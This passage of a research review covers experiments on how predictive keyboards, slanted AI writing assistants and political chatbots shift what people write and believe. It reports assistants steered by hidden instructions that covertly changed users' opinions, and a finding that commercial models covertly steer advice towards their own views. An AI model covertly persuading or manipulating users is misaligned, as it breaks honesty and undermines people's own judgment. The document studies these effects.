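Everyone in this experiment wrote with suggestions, so the scores can't show whether the positive keyboard intensified praise, as Arnold and colleagues interpreted the result, or the negative keyboard dampened it. Some participants may also have guessed the experiment's purpose, since the survey after each review asked about the tone of the shortcuts. People commented more favourably on the positive keyboard, so a company that chose between the two by user satisfaction might well pick the more slanted one.

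### Shorter captions with fewer surprises

In the 2020 experiment, Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on their phones, which produced 1,308 captions. Each person wrote four captions with suggestions always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with a keyboard that showed suggestions only when the model was fairly confident.

The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They also applied this test to captions written with suggestions off, so they could compare them directly with captions written with suggestions on.

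| Suggestions shown | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Total words | Captions with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 | 73 of 436 |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 | 27 of 436 |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 | 24 of 436 |

When the keyboard constantly showed suggestions, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption than they did without suggestions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). Hiding the less confident suggestions, as Gmail's Smart Compose does, interrupts writers less often, but the reduction was nearly as large.

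The suggestions also cut the share of captions with typos from 17 per cent to about 6 per cent and sped up typing for most people, especially slower typists. When participants chose the most helpful keyboard for accuracy, for specificity and for speed, they picked constant suggestions 206 times, confident suggestions 101 times and no suggestions 20 times. They could see their captions while they chose, so most of them apparently didn't notice the missing words or didn't mind.

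Whether the change matters depends on the text. The instructions were to write captions that were concise as well as specific, so losing a word may do no harm. Harvard SEAS's news release *Predictive text systems change what we write* contrasted a caption written with suggestions, "a train pulling into a quaint train station", with one twice as long about "an old brown train". Those captions differ by eight words, but the average difference was less than one.

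### Skipping and substitution

Captions were shorter with suggestions on. If people had simply been saving effort, their captions should have been shortest when they had to type every letter. Arnold and colleagues proposed two explanations after seeing the data, so both are conjectures that still need to be tested.

A writer who accepts a keyboard's suggestion may skip a word they would otherwise have typed. Suppose someone is writing "a tennis player is swinging his racket on a green tennis court". If the keyboard offers "tennis" just before they type "green" and they tap it, the caption loses the colour of the court. Writers may also substitute a predictable word for an unpredictable one. For example, someone captioning a photograph of a baseball game may accept "man" when they would have written "hitter".

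To see how often a suggestion could lead writers to skip a word, the researchers examined the 436 captions written without suggestions. They found 488 places where the keyboard would have offered the word after next, and 69 per cent of the captions had at least one. The words that could have been skipped included "red", "white" and "small". In 202 of these places, the word that could have been skipped was itself predictable.

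These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each mechanism contributed. Constant suggestions shortened captions by 0.76 words. If skipping caused all of the shortening, and 41 per cent of the skipped words were predictable, then skipping removed 0.31 predictable and 0.45 unpredictable words. But the number of predictable words rose by 0.38, so substitution must have added 0.38 + 0.31 = 0.69 of them. On these assumptions, substitution accounts for about 60 per cent of the lost unpredictable words and skipping for the rest.

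In an exploratory count, captions written with constant suggestions had about 0.3 fewer adjectives on average, including 0.14 fewer colour words. Arnold and colleagues also warned of a feedback loop, because text that people write with suggestions will help train later keyboards.

A commercial keyboard can reduce the loss by learning the writer's own habits. Chen and colleagues combined Smart Compose's general model with a small model of each user's sent emails:

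P(next word) = α × P(personal model) + (1 − α) × P(general model)

In their tests, the combination worked best with α at 0.4, and users clicked suggestions about 6 per cent more often once the personal model was live. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, this personalisation is on by default. It makes suggestions sound more like the writer's earlier emails, but a word the writer rarely uses is still unlikely to appear.

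Writers can also take an idea from a suggestion without accepting its wording. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) observed 14 people writing film reviews and found that phrases they did not accept could still change their overall plan. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found the same pattern in 1,291 sessions with an AI assistant that favoured one side in essays about social media. Essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for the text writers had accepted. In interviews, writers said they felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

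### Suggested replies and the tone of a conversation

Messaging apps offer whole replies, such as "sounds good", that a user can send with one tap. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues tested these replies in two experiments in which pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue online (*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, 2023).

In the larger experiment, with 291 pairs, both people in a pair saw Google's suggested replies, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions, or no suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive or Google suggestions. Google's suggestions had about the same effect as the all-positive ones, but they did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

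When Hohenstein and colleagues left out the suggested replies that people had sent, the remaining messages hardly differed in tone, so the effect came from using the suggestions, not from reading them. But in the reviews and essays, writers picked up ideas from suggestions they never accepted. The type of writing may explain the difference, because a one-tap reply is already complete, while an essay gives the writer room to develop a suggested idea.

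The other experiment, with 219 pairs, randomly gave some people Google's suggested replies. These suggestions made up 14 per cent of messages, and people who had them sent about 10 per cent more messages per minute. There was also some evidence that the effect spread between partners, as people whose partners used more suggested replies sent more positive messages, even in their own words. The larger experiment found no such change in the messages people wrote themselves, so this result is uncertain.

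People rated partners who used more suggested replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But they gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using suggested replies. Their suspicions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). The suspicion may not have caused the low ratings, since someone who finds a partner cold might conclude that a machine wrote the messages.

### Google's ban on gendered pronouns

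While Harvard researchers were measuring how slanted suggestions affect writing, Google found a gender slant in its own product. In January 2018, a company scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" into Smart Compose, which suggested asking whether the recipient wanted to meet "him". Chen and colleagues report that the same sentence with "nurse" in place of "investor" produced "her".

Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’* (2018) reports that the team of about 15 people tried several ways to correct the bias but found none that was reliable. They therefore blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. The block affected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions Smart Compose would otherwise have made, and Google applied it to suggested replies too. It was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018, according to Mashable's *Google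 got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*, but the public didn't learn of it until that November.

The block makes sense for email. The investor is usually a real person whose gender the writer knows, so a wrong pronoun is a factual mistake and possibly an insult. Google lost very little by avoiding that mistake. But the block covered only pronouns, and in late 2018 the company's phone keyboard still completed "police" as "policeman". Blocking a suggestion also doesn't change the writer's own assumptions, which matters more when the writer is inventing a character.

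### Suggestions that go against stereotypes

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested whether a keyboard can counter those assumptions. They analysed short stories that 414 people wrote on their phones, starting from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". The keyboard gave 74 people no suggestions and showed the other 340 single-word suggestions that pushed some stories towards a stereotype and others away from it, such as "he" or "she" for the doctor.

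The table converts their results into the percentage of characters who went against the stereotype, leaving out stories where the character's gender was unclear. The stereotype is a man for detectives, presidents and doctors, and a partner of the opposite sex for the two weddings.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 13.4% | 8.9% | 42.2% |
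| President | 6.4% | 2.8% | 29.6% |
| Doctor | 13.6% | 11.7% | 44.8% |
| Joe's partner | 7.7% | 8.2% | 25.0% |
| Sherry's partner | 15.0% | 10.8% | 41.0% |

Anti-stereotypical suggestions significantly changed the stories in every case except Joe's wedding. Characters who fitted the stereotype still outnumbered the others in every row, even though the keyboard suggested only the opposite. Writers were more likely to reject a word that made the detective or president a woman than one that made the character a man. Some suggestions had almost no effect. When the keyboard suggested words that made the president threatening, only 8 of 162 stories portrayed the president that way, about the same rate as in the other stories.

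Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference compared with no suggestions, apparently because most people were already writing stereotypical stories. But the comparison group had only 74 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The share of presidents who were women fell by more than half.

Baumler and Daumé suggest that stereotypes may be harder to change than opinions, or that single words may be too weak to change them. The Harvard results support the second explanation, since phrases influenced writers more than single words did. Repeating Baumler and Daumé's experiment with longer suggestions would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

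### Correcting bias through suggestions

The uneven response means that a balanced keyboard will not produce balanced stories. Baumler and Daumé estimated the results of less extreme keyboards by drawing a straight line between the two they had tested. For detectives, the percentages in the table give roughly:

percentage of women in the stories = 8.9 + 33.3x, where x is the share of stories in which the keyboard suggests a woman.

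If the keyboard suggests women half the time (x = 0.5), about 25.5 per cent of the detectives in the stories will be women. In the United States, 26.3 per cent of real detectives were women in 2023. A keyboard that suggested women at that rate would lead to only 17.7 per cent of fictional detectives being women. It would have to suggest women 52.2 per cent of the time to match the real share, and suggesting them every time would raise the share to only 42 per cent. The line assumes that each story gets suggestions of one gender. A keyboard that offered "he" and "she" side by side might have even less effect, because writers could pick the one they expected.

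A developer who wants a given mix of characters therefore has to overcorrect. Overcorrecting may be acceptable in fiction, but in an email about a real detective it would produce more of the wrong guesses that Google's ban was meant to prevent. A keyboard would need to detect which kind of text the user is writing, and its developer would have to decide which mix is fair.

Another approach is to make people think harder about each suggestion. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes that writers build an AI's revision by choosing from three options at each step. In its example, a writer rejects "revolutionized" as exaggerated, then reconsiders what her introduction should say. Baumler and Daumé's participants also chose their words one at a time, but still mostly wrote stereotypical characters. Choosing gives people more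 control without making them question their own assumptions.

Retraining could also undo a correction. Suppose a company starts with a keyboard whose suggestions make half of all detectives women, then trains each new version only on stories written with the previous one. If people keep responding as the formula predicts, the share of women in the suggestions falls from 50 per cent to 25.5, 17.4 and 14.7 per cent in the next three versions, and settles at about 13.3 per cent. Baumler and Daumé's participants wrote almost the same share, 13.4 per cent, without suggestions. To keep the correction, the company would have to reapply it each time it retrained the model.

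## Writing with an opinionated AI assistant

The slanted suggestions on Arnold and colleagues' keyboards changed what people wrote about restaurants without detectably changing their opinions of the restaurants. But the slant was mild, and only 38 people took part. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested a much stronger slant on 1,506 people and found that their reported opinions shifted too. Members of the same team have since run two more experiments on other topics and examined how writers respond to suggestions as they appear.

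### An assistant for or against social media

Participants, all in the United States, saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 people wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested text at the cursor whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. One group of 508 people had an assistant that argued social media is good for society, and another group of 491 had one that argued it is bad.

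The researchers created the slant by putting a hidden instruction before each participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good or bad. The model still tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Even then, the assistant took the intended side in 86 per cent of the full sentences it suggested, but in only 62 per cent of its endings to sentences the writer had begun.

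A separate group of 500 people judged which side each sentence in the posts took. The writers also answered survey questions, including whether social media is good for society.

| Assistant | Sentences calling social media good | Sentences calling it bad | Writers who said it is good | Writers who said it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Favourable | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
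| Critical | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues describe people with the favourable assistant as 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of favourable sentences rose from 28 to 45 per cent, a 1.6-fold increase.

To compare the effect on writing with the effect on opinions, the researchers divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

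d = (average with the assistant − average without it) / standard deviation

They scored a sentence as 1 if it called social media good, −1 if it called it bad, and 0 otherwise. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so d was 0.5. For the survey answers, d was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, so the effect on opinions was less than half as large as the effect on the text. If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that a random user of the favourable assistant had a more positive opinion than a random member of the control group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

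Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Haste contributed to the effect on the writing. The average moved by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it still moved by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, and about a quarter of them accepted no suggestions.

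Few participants noticed the slant. Even among participants whose own view the assistant contradicted, 52 per cent agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and only 30 per cent disagreed. About one in five of this group thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion". A model makes one opinion easier to express than another, and the writer's own opinion then shifts towards it. The idea extends research on defaults, which shows that people often choose the option that takes the least effort. In ordinary persuasion, someone writes a message to convince an audience, but latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it, since a model may favour one side by accident.

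The researchers asked participants about their earlier views only after the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made people feel bound to stick to it. But the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound, but the figures for people whom the assistant "contradicted" rely on these unreliable memories.

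### Opinions measured weeks beforehand

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, addressed this problem with Jakesch, Bhat and others in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. In the survey afterwards, the researchers mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

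On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. That is equivalent to almost half the group answering one step closer to the assistant's position and the rest not changing their answers. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information alone does not seem to explain the shift. But people given the list read the arguments only once, before they started writing, while the assistant kept suggesting text that fitted what the writer had just typed. The comparison therefore can't show whether the assistant's larger effect came from the act of writing or from the timing and repetition of the arguments.

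Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. Because this group selected itself, it may have differed from the control group to begin with. In the social media experiment, people who seemed to disagree with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out less favourable to testing than average, and comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

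In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

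People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not. This is stronger evidence than a difference between groups after the task, because it shows that individuals changed their answers. Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, but the effect also appeared with the death penalty, on which many Americans already have a view.

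### Reactive writing

Neither experiment shows what happens between a suggestion appearing and the writer stating an opinion. Bhat and colleagues investigated this by interviewing 19 people straight after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

Writers usually begin by searching their memories for something to say. The interviewees started this way too, but when they paused, a finished sentence appeared at the cursor within a second or two, and they began to read it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. They considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many accepted it if it was roughly compatible with their views. They then adjusted the wording or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept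 the main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because the writer responds to suggested ideas instead of starting with their own.

One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The suggestions raised real problems that the writer had not intended to discuss, namely fake news, mental health and harassment. Another interviewee read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing tab before reading to the end of the sentence.

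Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two writers who disliked the assistant's optimism argued against the points it raised, so it still affected which points they covered. A trained writer, who found the suggestions intrusive, typed faster to stop them from appearing.

Bhat and colleagues based their wider analysis on recordings of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment rather than on a new sample. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated that the control group's natural pauses would have left suggestions visible for only 72 seconds, so reading suggestions probably took up much of the time writers saved by typing less.

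The researchers then sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the essay would mention it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves.

If 20 per cent of writers would cover loneliness in their own words without seeing a suggestion about it, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 1.65 gives 0.41, or about 29 per cent of writers. On average, each extra suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it in the essay, about two of which the writer had typed.

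Some of this association may arise because the writer's topic influences the suggestions. The assistant continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone who has started writing about loneliness is more likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. The analysis counted topics over the whole session without separating words typed before a suggestion from words typed after it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. An experimenter could measure the suggestions' effect properly by choosing the topic of each one at random and counting only what the person writes afterwards.

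The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues compare this to research showing that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, even when it doesn't change their position on them.

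### Why opinions might follow the writing

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mental process behind the shift, and named three possible explanations from older psychology. All three start from the finding that suggestions lead people to write more one-sided essays.

One possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* explains that people feel discomfort when they notice a conflict between related thoughts, and this motivates them to remove the conflict. Someone who doubts the value of standardised tests but has just praised them in an essay can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tests are useful after all.

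Self-perception theory proposes that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as they would judge someone else, and this doesn't require them to feel any discomfort. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* quotes a summary of the idea, "as I hear myself talk, I learn what I believe". A writer without a firm view on testing might remember the favourable essay and conclude that they support testing.

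The remaining possible explanation is biased scanning. Writing one side of an argument brings that side's points to mind, and they are still easy to recall when the survey question appears. The writer may then sincerely report an opinion based on an unbalanced set of reasons.

Older experiments offer a way to test for dissonance. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* describes the usual method, in which students write an essay against their own view. The experimenter makes some feel free to refuse and others feel they have little choice. Those who feel free have no excuse for what they wrote, so dissonance theory predicts that their attitudes will change more.

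A 2024 replication by 39 laboratories did not support that prediction. Among the 4,898 people tested, attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups. The attitudes of people who wrote against their own view did differ from those of people who wrote a neutral essay. Writing one-sided text therefore seems to change attitudes, but perhaps not for the reason dissonance theory gives. One critic questioned whether the low-choice group really felt it had no choice. If those people felt free to choose, the test is less decisive.

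Choice can't distinguish dissonance from self-perception, however, because a person who was forced to write something learns little about their own beliefs from having written it. The paper on depressed mood cites an experiment on holiday destinations in which people's preferences shifted after a blind choice only if they believed that they had made the choice themselves, and not if a computer had made it. Researchers would need several tests to separate the explanations:

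| Change to the writing experiment | Dissonance predicts | Self-perception predicts | Biased scanning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require writers to use the suggestions | A smaller shift | A smaller shift | About the same shift |
| Suggest a slightly stronger version of the writer's own view | Little shift | A shift | A shift |
| Ask writers to list opposing arguments before the survey | About the same shift | About the same shift | A smaller shift |

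A questionnaire given after people write an essay could miss the discomfort that caused them to change their attitude. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* argues that people who resolve the conflict by changing their attitude may end up with positive feelings about the essay.

The existing results don't rule out any of the three explanations. Interviewees felt in control of what they wrote, and both dissonance and self-perception depend on that feeling. The interviews also suggest that people who accepted no suggestions may still have written a more one-sided essay in their own words, so any of the three could explain their shift in opinion. If opinions shifted even among people whose essays didn't lean towards the assistant's side, that would be evidence against dissonance and self-perception.

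Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether the assistant simply taught people new arguments. They doubted this because the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and they expected arguments to persuade people gradually. That reasoning is weak because the essays don't show when the writers' opinions changed. Accepting the assistant's text could tilt the first sentence immediately. The later comparison with a list of arguments is better evidence that information was not the whole cause.

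The researchers also suggested that people may have deferred to the assistant as they might to a person. Most participants thought it had expertise, including 66 per cent of those it seemed to contradict, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

### Why warnings failed

In their experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who led the project, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to help because similar ones protect people against misinformation.

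The news accounts describe the warning differently. Naaman recalled telling people that the AI would be biased, Scientific American mentions a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares it with ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. The wording matters because a general notice about mistakes gives a writer no reason to distrust a reasonable argument for one side. Most of the suggestions were probably not mistakes, and around three-quarters of participants who had AI help called them "reasonable and balanced".

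Warnings can work in other tasks. Alerts partly protected people from slanted search rankings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT persuaded people less in conversation after they read that its training data favoured the opposing party. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong advice on some of them, then classified more without it. A warning made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors on the later samples.

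In each of those tasks, people could treat the AI or search engine as a source separate from themselves and discount its output. A writer who has accepted a suggestion and added a personal example may no longer think of the argument as the AI's. A writer who is warned beforehand has to spot bias in sentences they mostly agree with, and by the time a later warning comes, they have already made the argument their own. This explanation fits the interviews on reactive writing, but no experiment has tested it directly.

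A different kind of warning also failed in a British study. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write a paragraph on a political issue, then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. In one experiment, some of the 669 writers had to acknowledge a notice about the AI's known effects, such as its tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited no more often than those who saw no notice, and they were just as likely to prefer the AI's version. The experiment did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed.

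If warnings don't help, changing when writers turn to AI might. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that the starting idea is his. Bhat and colleagues suggest showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting ideas that could change the argument in a sidebar. They also recommend offering several alternatives, because a single polished sentence can look like the default.

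Some evidence supports writing first, though it concerns reasoning rather than opinions. In *Borrowed or kept?*, a 2026 trial, people who produced their own ideas before using AI scored 0.17 points higher on a later unaided essay than on their first one, on a seven-point scale, while people who adopted the AI's text directly scored 0.49 points lower. The second group also had less writing practice during the trial, which could explain part of the drop. The main analysis covered only 659 of the 900 people who entered the trial.

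### From slanted assistants to ordinary ones

Jakesch and colleagues made their assistant far more one-sided than most commercial products to find out whether such an effect was possible. They found this difficult, which suggests that an ordinary assistant would often continue in the writer's own direction. It might then strengthen opinions people already hold, without moving everyone to the same side.

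The British study supports this for how writers come across. Its main experiment used ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, with no instruction to favour either side. Readers rated the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The 1,501 writers had approved these paragraphs, usually without changing a word, and preferred them to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Self-perception theory predicts that some writers would adopt the stronger version of their opinion after approving it, but that is still an open question.

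Such text can also influence its readers. In another experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than paragraphs people had written alone, again on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little. Latent persuasion could therefore reach people who never use an assistant, although these effects on readers are small.

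A developer can reduce the exaggeration, but users may like the result less. Röttger and colleagues first told the AI to preserve the writer's position, which made no significant difference. They then had the AI produce several drafts and used trained models to choose the one whose apparent position was closest to the writer's own. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. The chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident, qualities that writers liked.

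Commercial models can also favour a particular side. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. On questions about student debt and drug prices, every reply from Grok began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet instead offered to test the user's view and then gave the strongest case for it. The study concerned advice, so it doesn't show how strongly these models would lean when finishing someone's sentence. But it makes it more plausible that they would slant many users' writing in the same direction, rather than just follow each writer's view.

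The experiments may also overstate the effect because participants had little at stake. They were writing for pay, on a topic someone else had chosen, and nobody they knew would read the result. A person writing to an employer or a member of parliament would probably check suggestions more carefully. But the participants used the assistant only once, for a few minutes, whereas people use commercial products every day.

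Experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to give the answers they think researchers want, is a less convincing explanation. Only about 14 per cent of people in the 2023 experiment guessed that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, and in the later work, unrelated questions helped to hide the purpose. The warnings told people outright that the assistant was biased, but the shift stayed about the same. If participants had been adjusting their answers to suit the researchers, such a strong hint would probably have changed those answers.

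No one knows how long the shift lasts, because all the experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. Biased scanning would fit that view, since people should find the arguments harder to recall as days pass. If people have instead revised their idea of what they believe, the change could last longer. Naaman told Science News that as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but these experiments measured opinions about policy, not votes.

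The 2026 experiments repeated the main finding with new topics and newer models, but four of their six authors had also worked on the 2023 study. No outside team appears to have replicated the shift in opinions or published a failed attempt. The restaurant experiment came closest to a null result, but it was too small to be conclusive. As a rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups needs about 16 / d² people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For an effect of 0.2, that means 400 people per group, more than ten times the number who tried the slanted keyboards.

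## Experiments on belief change through AI answers and conversation

A system that answers questions or argues a point in conversation leaves people with less to do than autocomplete or predictive text does. They still have to read the results after picking a search suggestion, or finish the essay after accepting an inline one. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election to look for information relevant to their choice.

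### One answer in a box or from a speaker

Epstein's institute, which ran the experiments on search suggestions and votes, also tested short answers. In 2022 Epstein and colleagues reported three experiments with 1,736 Americans on what they call the answer bot effect. As in the earlier experiments, participants read short biographies of two candidates for Australian prime minister and chose a candidate before and after using the system.

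Since 2014, Google has shown answer boxes, which give a short reply above the search results. In the first experiment, 421 people saw search results that favoured one candidate, and about half of them also saw an answer box that favoured the same candidate. Support for that candidate rose by 44.1 per cent without the box and 48.7 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

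In the second experiment, all 177 participants saw search results that alternated between the candidates. Some also saw a box that called one "the better candidate" and criticised the other. Support for the recommended candidate rose by 38.6 per cent, but participants' ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the two candidates were did not change significantly. Participants seem to have followed the recommendation without forming a better opinion of the candidate. Following a recommendation is easy when the vote is hypothetical and the candidates are unfamiliar, and few real answer boxes contain such a blunt endorsement.

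In the third experiment, 1,138 participants saw no search results and instead chose questions for an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to answer. It might reply that one candidate wanted closer ties with the United States and the other wanted more trade with Russia and China. One slanted answer raised the favoured candidate's support by 43.8 per cent, four by 59.5 per cent and six by 65.8 per cent. Only 5 per cent of people who heard one slanted answer reported any bias, compared with 41 per cent of those who heard six.

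AI-written summaries now often appear where the answer box used to. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested these summaries and found that they also affect opinions.

### Political conversations with chatbots

Two much larger projects on conversation appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

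Talking to GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 10 points, 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the advantage of conversation was 3.6 points. But a conversation usually contains far more text than one message, so the extra effect may come partly from its length. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results may differ because a three-point gap is hard to detect without a very large sample.

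Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, although many people have feared such targeting most.

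Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use facts. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model instructed to make up information produced more false claims but persuaded people no better.

For the *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements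 tested in the previous two US elections.

Chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The largest shift came in an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Massachusetts voters had probably heard far less about psychedelics than Americans had about Trump and Harris, which may partly explain why the shift was larger in Massachusetts.

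These effects partly lasted. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### Chatbots against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer chatbots with skilled human persuaders, again on British policy issues. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The chatbots' effect was 4.6 points larger than that of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

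Forty-three of the debaters then practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, both compared with a conversation about something else.

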